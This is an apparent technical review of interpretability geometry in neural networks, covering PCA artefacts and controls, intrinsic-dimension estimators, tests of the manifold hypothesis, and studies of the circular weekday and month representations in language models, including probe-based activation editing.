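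In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) wrote an algorithm that forces measurements of cells into any chosen outline, including an elephant. They scored the result on how well it preserved distances within and between cell types. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, so a picture can score as well as the standard ones even when someone chose its shape in advance.

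Any flat picture involves some distortion. In six dimensions, seven points can all be equally far from one another, as seven unrelated concepts might be. The closest arrangement in a plane puts six points at the corners of a regular hexagon and the seventh at its centre, so the longest distance is twice the shortest. Even this least distorted picture shows a ring of six, although the concepts are unrelated.

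### Choosing the plane, the layer and the points

Calendar order around a ring is weaker evidence against chance for days of the week than for months, where it nearly rules chance out. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 5,040 ways. Of these, 14 are in calendar order, because the sequence can start on any day and run in either direction. That is one in 360. For twelve months, 24 of the 479,001,600 arrangements are in calendar order, or one in 19,958,400.

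These figures assume that the researcher looked at one plot. Seven centroids have at most six principal components, which form 15 pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are 480 plots to look through. If they were independent, the chance that at least one showed structureless points in calendar order would be

1 − (359/360)⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true chance is lower, but still well above one in 360. For the months of the year, the same search covers 1,760 plots, and the chance is still only about one in 11,000. A ring of months in the right order is much stronger evidence than a ring of weekdays. Neither ring rules out a horseshoe, which also shows its points in the correct order.

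If the centroids of the seven days span six dimensions, a search over all planes, not just those of the principal components, will always find one where the days form a ring in calendar order. This is because a linear map can send the centroids to any seven positions in a plane, including the corners of a regular heptagon. A circular probe searches for such a map by learning two directions in the activations, one to predict the cosine of a day's angle on the ring and one to predict the sine. With seven centroids in 4,096 dimensions, it can fit alphabetical order as perfectly as calendar order. Testing the probe on new sentences about the same days doesn't solve this problem, because it would still succeed for any order if the days form well-separated clusters. A better test is to fit the probe on six days and check where it places the seventh.

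The choice of inputs also affects the result, since PCA computes its components from all the points. According to Lund University, Elhaik studied this in genetics, where researchers use PCA to place an unknown sample on a map of known populations. By changing the number and type of reference samples, Elhaik could put the unknown sample close to almost any population. Adding months to a plot of weekdays, or using more prompts about one day than another, can shift the components in the same way.

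Centroid plots hide the spread of individual activations, and many also connect the centroids with a line, which makes a ring easier to see whether or not the points suggest one. *Context Is King* draws two such lines through the same points, one in normal weekday order and one in the order the prompt imposes. The line in the wrong order crosses itself repeatedly, so the two are easy to tell apart.

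### Controls

Activations in a language model tend to point in similar directions, so they occupy a narrow cone. Researchers often compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. In *Context Is King*, the average similarity between neighbouring days was 0.986 in the imposed order and 0.979 in the normal week. The direction shared by all the days accounts for most of both figures. Mean-centring removes that direction by subtracting the average centroid from each centroid. Afterwards, the rank correlation between the dissimilarities and the number of steps round the ring was 0.84 for the imposed order and −0.04 for the normal one. PCA includes mean-centring, and straight-line distances don't need it, since subtracting the same vector from every point leaves them unchanged.

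Label shuffling tests whether a correlation like 0.84 could arise by chance. It reassigns the centroids' names at random and recomputes the score, leaving the cone and all the distances unchanged. *Context Is King* did this 2,000 times for each of ten imposed orders. In its two main models, no shuffle reached the real score for concepts with twelve members, and at most 0.8% did for concepts with seven. The share for seven could not be much lower, because one shuffle in 360 reproduces the same ring.

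Another control is to compute the score from distances in the full space as well as in the two-dimensional plot. For Gemma-31B, the correlation was 0.81 in the plot and 0.82 in the full space. For Qwen-27B, it fell from 0.78 to 0.65, so the plot made the ring look tidier than it was.

None of these controls can tell a ring from a horseshoe. Seven evenly spaced points on a straight line, in the right order, have a rank correlation of 0.62 with an ideal ring and would probably pass a shuffle test. *Context Is King* therefore also computes the correlation with an ideal line and subtracts it, and measures the closure ratio, adapted from the work of Diaconis and colleagues:

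closure ratio = distance from last item to first / typical distance between neighbours

A closed ring has a ratio of about 1, and an open curve has a larger one. These are the values for three ideal arrangements of seven points, with straight-line distances in the full space:

| Arrangement | Correlation with a ring | Correlation with a line | Closure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced ring | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
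| Straight line | 0.62 | 1 | 6 |
| Random walk in many dimensions | 0.62 | 1 | 2.4 |

When the prompt only listed the weekdays in a new order, Gemma-31B's activations had a closure ratio of 2.09, much closer to the random walk's value than to the ring's. When the prompt also stated that the first day follows the last, the ratio fell to 1.09. The ratio should be computed in the full space, because some projections bring the ends of an open curve together. For instance, a random walk projected onto its second and fourth components ends where it began. The ratio also depends heavily on a single distance, so when there are few points, it is best to report the ratio for several sets of prompts.

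### When a wave carries information

A component can be a wave because of smoothness and still measure something important. Park (2025), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows this for physical systems on grids whose opposite edges join. If the system behaves the same everywhere on the grid, the components are waves, whatever the physics. In one of Park's examples, particles multiply and die out along a ring of sites. The density of particles distinguishes the surviving phase from the dying one, and this density is a wave of zero frequency. PCA can locate a change of phase if its leading component is related to the quantity that changes there, and otherwise it fails. Knowing that a component is a wave isn't enough to tell whether it is related to that quantity.

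Comparing the wave with a measurement that does not depend on PCA can help show whether it comes from the model or the method. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) follows small transformers through 150,000 training steps as they learn to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The second principal component rises and then turns back, as it would for a random walk. The paper warns about this resemblance and treats the turning points as meaningful only because they coincide with the moments when the models did best on unfamiliar tasks. Other details of the curves are less reliable because they changed considerably when the team sampled training at even intervals.

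Raw data can also help show whether a shape comes from the method. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* reports a ring in a PCA plot of brain activity and uses the angle around it to track repeating sequences. The same sequences appear in the cells' activity when it is sorted but not projected, which a phantom oscillation would not explain.

Resampling the observations is less helpful here. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a guide to analysing brain recordings, suggests drawing 1,000 resamples to put a 95% confidence interval around each PCA trajectory. This can show whether two trajectories differ by more than sampling error. But if smoothness causes an arch, the arch will appear in nearly every resample, and the interval around it may be very narrow.

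Under the heading "Are Principal Components Meaningful?", Kitouni and colleagues examined networks trained to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. In PCA plots, the vectors that the networks had learned for these numbers formed a helix. When the team set all but the leading components to zero, the predictions lost little accuracy. This shows that the leading components contain most of the useful information, but not that the helix matters, because the same would hold if the points formed an arch. The plots also separated even numbers from odd ones. This split has a physical explanation, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, and smoothness would not produce it.

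Kitouni and colleagues then fitted a helix to the points and changed its dimensions. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, by a constant. Widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions, which they link to the term for proton-neutron imbalance in a standard formula for this energy. The output therefore depends on the shape in specific ways, although they had chosen the part of the plot that looked most like a helix. Their comparison between training tasks does not have this weakness. Networks trained on many different properties put the numbers at least partly in order, but the helix appeared only in those that had learned to predict binding energy. If order and smoothness were enough to produce a helix, the other networks should have had one too.

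## Intrinsic dimension, and whether activations form a manifold

The helix that Kitouni and colleagues found takes three principal components to draw, but one number, the distance along it, is enough to locate any point on it. Intrinsic dimension is a count of this second kind. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define it for a manifold as the number of coordinates that describe the neighbourhood of any point, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and spans two dimensions. The rippled curve

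(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t)

also has intrinsic dimension 1, because t alone fixes the position, but PCA finds six components with equal variance.

The two counts can differ greatly in real networks. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. About 200 principal components covered 90% of the variance, while the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 18. Random Gaussian points with the same variances and correlations gave an estimate about a hundred times higher. The low figure therefore reflects structure in the activations that PCA cannot detect.

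### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The most common estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, derived it from how volume grows with radius.

Suppose the points have constant density out to the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so a ball that is μ times narrower has μ⁻ᵈ of the volume. The chance that the first neighbour lies inside this smaller ball is

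P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ⁻ᵈ.

The density has dropped out. It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an average of 1/d, and for N points the maximum-likelihood estimate is

d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

Take five points on a line, at positions 0, 1, 4, 6 and 13:

| Position | r₁ | r₂ | r₂/r₁ | ln(r₂/r₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.92 |
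| 13 | 7 | 9 | 1.29 | 0.25 |

The logarithms add up to 4.06, so the estimate is 5/4.06 = 1.23, compared with a true dimension of 1. If the ratios are independent, the random error for N points is about 1/√N of the estimate, or 45% for five points and 1% for 10,000.

Ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.007 in 100. In a perfect ring of seven weekday centroids, the two nearest neighbours of every point are equally far away, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is zero, and the estimated dimension of the circle is infinite. The method assumes randomly scattered points, so it suits clouds of individual activations but not centroids.

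### What distorts the estimate

More data reduces the random error but does not always remove the bias. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance to a neighbour takes 2ᵈ times as many points, or over a million times as many when d is 20. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore far away in high dimensions, and the density may change a lot between the point and its second neighbour. Ansuini and colleagues found TwoNN accurate up to a dimension of about 20 and treat higher estimates as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested estimators on artificial manifolds and found that the amount by which they underestimate the dimension grows drastically with the true dimension.

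Uneven density can make the estimate badly wrong even when the sample is fairly large. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers and got an estimate of 6. After they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios, the estimate was 22. The same trimming hardly changed the estimates for an evenly filled 14-dimensional cube or a rolled-up sheet. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) lists curvature and edges as further sources of bias. It also notes that PCA applied to a point's k nearest neighbours can never give a dimension above k, so a low estimate from that method may only reflect the choice of k.

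With noisy data, a larger sample can make the estimate worse. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat plane and added a very small amount of noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct answer, 2. In larger samples, the neighbours were so close together that the noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend estimating the dimension at many sample sizes and trusting the estimate only where it stays level.

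GRIDE, a later version of TwoNN, estimates dimension at larger scales without discarding data by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. Not every data set has a range of scales over which the estimate stays roughly constant. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) reports that one estimator, applied to a model that turns locations into vectors, gave a dimension of about 12 with five neighbours and nearly 99 with 200.

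### Profiles across layers

Ansuini and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of activations in 14 image classifiers, using 500 photographs from each of seven categories. In most of the networks, the dimension rose to a peak of 100 to 120 within the first 20% to 40% of the layers and then fell. In the last hidden layer, measured on photographs from all categories, it ranged from about 12 to 25, and the networks with lower values made fewer errors on new images (a correlation of 0.94). In untrained networks, the dimension stayed flat across layers. Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, still had a high dimension in the final layers.

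Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found a similar early peak in intrinsic dimension in transformers trained on proteins and on images. In the protein models, the dimension peaked at 20 to 32, depending on model size, then dropped to 5 to 7 for more than half of the layers. In the image models, it fell only to about 22, and the larger models had a second, shallower peak. Information about meaning, such as the class of an image or distant kinship between proteins, was easiest to read after the first peak, where the dimension was low.

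Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They ran 20-token passages through five models with about 7 billion parameters each and applied GRIDE to the activations at the last token. The estimated intrinsic dimension was in the tens, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and it peaked in all five models. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 in four of them, and ran from about layer 17 to 23 in the fifth, OPT. Probes for grammar and plausibility came close to their best accuracy during the peak, while a probe for sentence length got worse. The peak therefore seems to mark the point where the activations have come to represent what a passage means.

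Two results support a link with language processing. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in all layers. In Pythia, a model with public training checkpoints, the peak grew during training. They also report that models with an earlier peak predict text better (rank correlation 0.65), but this evidence is weaker because the 15 data points come from only five models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that they disagree with Valeriani and colleagues partly because the earlier team averaged over all tokens and used a different kind of probe.

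Later measurements show the same broad pattern. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 in open models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 entries. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds the middle-layer peak using TwoNN on 100-word passages. It also finds a second peak in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

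### Which words are in the sample

The choice of text can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) ran 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition through Qwen3-8B. The nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, as their wider range of meanings might suggest. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each type, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

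This happens because activations for the same word cluster together. With N passages and n different words, each word has N/n passages. If the estimator looks at k neighbours and k is smaller than N/n, all of them can be other uses of the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. If k is much larger, most neighbours are other words, and the estimate describes how words differ from one another. The switch begins when

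n = N/k.

Osman and colleagues confirmed this formula in eight models without fitting any parameters. The first comparison used k = 128, with about 233 passages per preposition and about four per noun, so the two estimates measured different things.

The middle-layer peak appeared on both sides of the switch, so it is one of the more robust findings in this literature. A sharp second peak appeared in late layers only when the sample was close to the switching point. Near that point, clusters for different words start to overlap, and the estimator moves from one regime to the other partway through the network. The late peaks in ordinary text could have the same cause, since any natural sample mixes very common words with rare ones. Researchers have also proposed using intrinsic dimension to detect machine-written text or false answers, and these uses need the same check on vocabulary.

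### Whether a layer can raise the dimension

Schulte and Rügamer object to the usual reading of these profiles. Most network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they multiply the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a surface into a curve but cannot turn a curve into a surface, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The early rise in image networks must therefore come from the estimator, and its bias must vary between layers, because a constant bias would not change the shape of the profile.

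This argument applies less directly to language models. The measurements use only the last token, but attention brings in information from the other tokens. The last token's activation therefore depends on more than its own activation one layer earlier, so its dimension could rise without contradicting the theorem.

Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument for this case. A vocabulary is finite, so prompts of limited length produce a finite set of activations, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. This is true, but it concerns distances far smaller than any estimator uses. An estimate from activations applies to one range of distances, and the dimension there can differ from the formal one. Facco and colleagues illustrate the difference with a molecule of N atoms. It formally has 3N coordinates, but most are so stiff that the useful dimension is the number of directions in which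 the molecule moves easily.

The profile still needs an explanation. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three language models and found that distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which moved their ratios towards 1 and raised the dimension estimates. Activations also got longer, but scaling them all by the same factor would not change the ratios. The entropy of the principal components, which is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions, matched the profile better, rising and falling almost in step with the estimated dimension.

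*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes how this could work. If one coordinate of a surface is stretched enough, neighbouring points in a finite sample differ almost entirely along that coordinate, and the measured dimension is close to 1. A layer that undoes the stretch raises the estimate without changing the surface's dimension. On this account, the peak reflects a real change in the network, in which variance spreads over more directions, but the model need not have added any coordinates.

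### Testing the manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is that data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. Without further conditions, no finite sample could refute it, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough. A testable version has to limit the bending, usually by requiring a minimum reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single closest point on it. For a circle, the reach is the radius.

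At distances well below the reach, a d-dimensional manifold is nearly flat, so the number of data points within distance r of a given point should grow as rᵈ. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope d. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), Robinson, Dey and Chiang drew this graph for each token's embedding (the fixed vector that enters the first layer) in four models. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly (p < 0.001).

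They also tested a looser hypothesis, that the points form a fibre bundle, which allows for noise or fine detail around a simpler shape. In a long, thin strip, for example, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points when the radius is smaller than the strip's width, but only twice as many at larger radii, so the slope drops from 2 to 1. In a fibre bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows but never rise, so they could reject this hypothesis too wherever the slope rose significantly.

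| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle, at small and large radii | Median dimension, at small and large radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 and 7 | 389 and 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 and 1 | 4,096 and 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 and 2 | 48 and 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 and 0 | 108 and 5 |

The rejections cover about 0.1% of each vocabulary, roughly what a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance if the p-values were uncorrected. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the smallest p-value in each model would stay below 0.01 when multiplied by the number of tokens. The evidence that each model has at least one irregular token is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular token on the list is irregular.

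Robinson and colleagues also cite the spread of local dimensions as evidence against a connected manifold. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in GPT-2 the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531. Some of this spread must be estimation error, because such methods work poorly in high dimensions. The spread could also fit a weaker hypothesis, that the data lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence of this for images.

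Some of the irregular tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Robinson and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity causes the irregularity, but the same list includes "Malaysian" and "donor", which are less obviously ambiguous. Llemma and Mistral share a vocabulary but have different irregular tokens, so training must play a part as well as language.

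Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the reach by inspecting graphs for a random sample of tokens, and that a sharply curved manifold could still fit if the true reach is smaller than their estimate. They also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings carry through to the output of almost any transformer. They predict that prompts containing tokens with these irregularities will produce unstable answers, but they do not test this prediction.

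The test also does not cover the activations in later layers, where most of the reported circles and curves are. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposes that these activations lie on a smooth manifold, and cites as confirmation that, in six small models, their dimension is only 1% to 3% of the number of dimensions available. But a low dimension does not show that the activations form a manifold, smooth or otherwise. Two crossing lines have dimension 1 but do not form a manifold, because four branches meet where they cross. The path of a random walk with very small steps has dimension 2 in any space of two or more dimensions, and it is smooth nowhere. Confirming the proposal would require applying a test like Robinson and colleagues' to the activations themselves.

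### What a low estimate can support

An estimate of 10 means that about ten coordinates describe most of the variation around a typical point, at the distances the estimator examined. This limits how many properties can vary independently among similar inputs. The whole cloud can still span many more directions, as the rippled curve does, so the estimate is no guide to how many principal components to keep. A line, a circle and a knot all have dimension 1, so the estimate also cannot show whether the points form a loop.

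The intrinsic dimension also doesn't tell us what the coordinates represent. In the protein models, it is 5 to 7, close to the 6 to 12 that an earlier study obtained by comparing protein sequences without a neural network. This is good evidence that the models capture roughly as much variation as evolution has left in the sequences. To find out which properties of a protein the coordinates represent, researchers need labelled inputs and interventions, which they have mostly applied to one concept at a time.

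## The circle of weekdays and months in language models

Researchers have labelled and intervened on the day of the week more often than any other concept. Engels and colleagues found its circle in a search that did not target weekdays, and they defined when a circle counts as more than a pair of ordinary directions. By editing the circle while models were calculating dates, they showed that the models use the circle to determine the day.

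### When a feature needs two dimensions

A circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions, so the weekday circle might be just two one-dimensional features. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a feature can be split into lower-dimensional ones. They define a feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input in some set, such as all mentions of a weekday. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, in one of two ways.

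In the first, the groups are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

A feature can be reducible in two ways. In the first, it splits into independent parts. The latitude and longitude of a place are an example if we treat them as independent, although they occur together. In the second, the feature is a mixture: some of the points lie on a flat slice with fewer dimensions, and the others lie off it. A one-hot code for dog breeds is a mixture because it has one entry per breed, with a 1 for the given breed and a 0 everywhere else, so two breeds never occur together. If neither kind of split exists, the feature is irreducible.

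Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the team turned them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, in other words how many bits knowing one group reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin band:

M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where f is the feature, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε is 0.1. In a plane the band runs along a straight line, and its half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. In this table, the first four rows follow from the definitions, and the last is a measurement on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

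| Points in a plane | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot code for three equally common breeds | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |
| Uniform circle | Unlimited | 0.22 |
| Seven equally spaced points on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Weekday cluster in GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The three breeds sit at the corners of a triangle, and a line through two corners contains two thirds of the points. The Gaussian has the lowest mixture index, but its coordinates are independent. On the circle, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, so the information they share has no upper limit until the researchers sort the points into a grid. Neither score is enough alone, because the triangle's separability index is almost as high as that of the real weekdays.

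A perfect ring of seven points scores well, but it is a mixture under the strict definition because a line through any two of the points contains two sevenths of them. Whether the weekday feature is irreducible therefore depends partly on whether anything lies between the days.

### Finding the circles in a dictionary

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If an SAE had only two directions for a circle, both would be active for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. So it tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, each active for a small part of it. Neighbouring directions are similar, so a group of similar directions in the dictionary may indicate a feature with several dimensions. Grouping the directions recovered both circles almost exactly in a test on artificial data containing two circles in separate planes.

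For GPT-2 small, the team grouped the roughly 25,000 directions of a layer 7 SAE into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. They then ran text through the SAE and rebuilt each activation using only the directions in one cluster, skipping tokens that activated none of them. This removes most of what an activation at "Monday" contains besides the weekday. They then applied PCA to the rebuilt activations and inspected the plots for about 500 clusters by eye.

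Three clusters showed circles: days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. The weekday and month circles lay in the second and third principal components, and the year circle lay in the third and fourth. The first component mostly measured how strongly the feature was active, which also set the circle's radius, so the team suggests that the full shape is closer to a cone.

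The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th when all 1,000 clusters were scored by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. These are high ranks for shapes that had been picked out by eye, but they depend on the formula. Under another reasonable way of combining the two indices, the months fell to 105th, while the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th.

Years are the weakest of the three cases. They have an order but no cycle, since 1900 does not follow 1999, so the apparent circle could be a horseshoe. The team also did not test whether any model uses the circle of years.

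In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they trained SAEs on over a billion tokens. At layer 8, they linked each of the 65,536 directions to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. The circles of days and months appeared again, with some extra points. Tokens about the weekend lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January.

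They inspected about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters and found no other feature that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, whether the clustering missed them, or whether they had failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters.

Newer tools find more multidimensional structure. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) examines layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 with an autoencoder whose units can each cover several dimensions. With a sparsity constraint, five dimensions were enough to describe most units. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. Without the constraint, most units used every available dimension, so any estimate of how common multidimensional features are depends on the tool's training objective. *From Directions to Regions*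 (2026) replaces single directions as the basic unit with many local regions of the activations, each with its own few directions of variation. It cites the weekday study as one reason for this change.

### Editing the day during a calculation

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven durations give 49 weekday problems, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144 for months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

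| Model | Correct weekday answers, of 49 | Correct month answers, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

They then trained a circular probe on the activations at the day token. It first reduces each activation x to its five leading principal components, Wx, and then learns a linear map P to two numbers, fitted by least squares to the position

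circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. For months, 12 replaces 7. To change the day from α to α′, they replaced the whole activation with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a position in the plane back into principal components. The new activation therefore equals the average in every respect except its position on the circle. This is a demanding test, since the model has to get the day from two numbers. The team removed the rest because a model may keep backup copies of the day elsewhere in the activation.

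They measured success by subtracting the new answer's logit from the old answer's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, so a negative difference means the model scores the new answer higher. One baseline replaced the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day, another replaced only its five leading components, and a third replaced the entire activation with the average. In early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation, on both tasks and in both of the larger models. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token and no longer use it at its original position.

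The team also tested points off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they inserted points in 100 directions, at distances from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's answer for each. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so a point well inside or outside the circle produced much the same answer as the point on the circle in the same direction.

A probe fitted to 49 prompts might pick up peculiarities of those prompts. To check this, the researchers fitted a second probe within the plane that the SAE clustering had found at layer 8 of Mistral. At that layer it did slightly worse than the ordinary probe, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58 (more negative is better). They then used both probes, unchanged, to edit activations at layer 6. The SAE-plane probe still averaged −2.32, meaning the new answer was typically about ten times as probable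 as the old one. The ordinary probe averaged 0.029, so it no longer worked, since an edit that erased the old day without supplying a new one would average zero. The plane from the SAE, which was trained on far more varied text, is therefore less likely to be a product of the prompts or the layer.

### What the models do with the day

GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays, but its answers to these problems are no better than guesses. A model can evidently learn the circle without being able to calculate with it, as the explanation from word statistics predicts. Engels and colleagues found that both larger models failed almost completely on prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡", although adding weekdays is the same operation. Feucht and colleagues also got poor results from Llama 3.1 8B for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. If the models have a general method for adding around a circle, plain numbers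 do not seem to trigger it.

When a model moves slightly too far or not far enough around the circle, its wrong answer should be a day next to the correct one. In the team's published list, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers are exactly one day early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers are exactly one month early. This could be an error in the angle, or the model could be counting the starting day as day one. By contrast, Llama 3 8B's 20 wrong weekday answers are all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. For example, it gives Tuesday as the day after Thursday.

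Engels and colleagues suspected that the models were using trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do. PCA showed no obvious circle at the last token, where the answer forms, so they used regression to subtract what the starting day and the duration explained separately. In layer 25 of Mistral, these two variables accounted for 81.9% of the variance, and the remainder showed a clear circle of answers. Adding that circle to the regression raised the figure to 91.2%.

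A circle of answers shows how the model stores the result, which may differ from how it computes the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to layer 18, several layers before the circle of answers appears. In that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP, add the month's number to the duration, and the same neurons add ordinary numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The neurons work with cycles of 2, 5, 10 and other lengths suited to decimal numbers, but none has a cycle of 7 or 12.

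This explains a pattern that is hard to reconcile with rotation. On a circle, four months after November is no harder than four months after January. But Llama 3.1 8B answered all month questions correctly when the sum stayed within the year and only 55% of them when it ran past December. For weekdays, the figures were 95% and 65%. The model often had the right decimal sum even when its answer was wrong. When it failed a month question, such as twenty months after October, copying the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

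The two sets of experiments are compatible. Editing the circle at the day token changes which day the model starts from, so the answer changes accordingly, whatever method of addition follows. The edits therefore establish that the circle encodes the day, but not how the model calculates the answer. The decimal method has so far been traced only in Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't evidence for or against rotation in Mistral.

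### Between Monday and Tuesday

The points for "weekend" and "winter" suggest that positions between the named days and months might also have meanings. Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" at layer 30 of Mistral. The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday, which they took as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

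Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B, but found it was small. No time of day moved the activation by more than 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Most of the information about the hour lay in directions nearly perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays.

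Interventions confirmed that the model represents the time of day at the weekday token but does not use the weekday ring to predict the hour. The team used prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation at "Wednesday" halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in the direction that separates late from early, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

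A position between two days could also mean that the model is unsure which one applies. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring, and their average radius shrank by 21% to 27%. Their angles stayed close to one day or the other, but for neighbouring days the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

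*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* provides the strongest evidence for continuity. Moving the activation along a fitted curve from one day to another changed the answer smoothly through the days in between, while moving it in a straight line between the same points made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours. But these edits were at layer 28 of 32, where activations translate almost directly into output probabilities. Gupta and colleagues also found a smooth response at that layer, but when they moved along the ring at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between.

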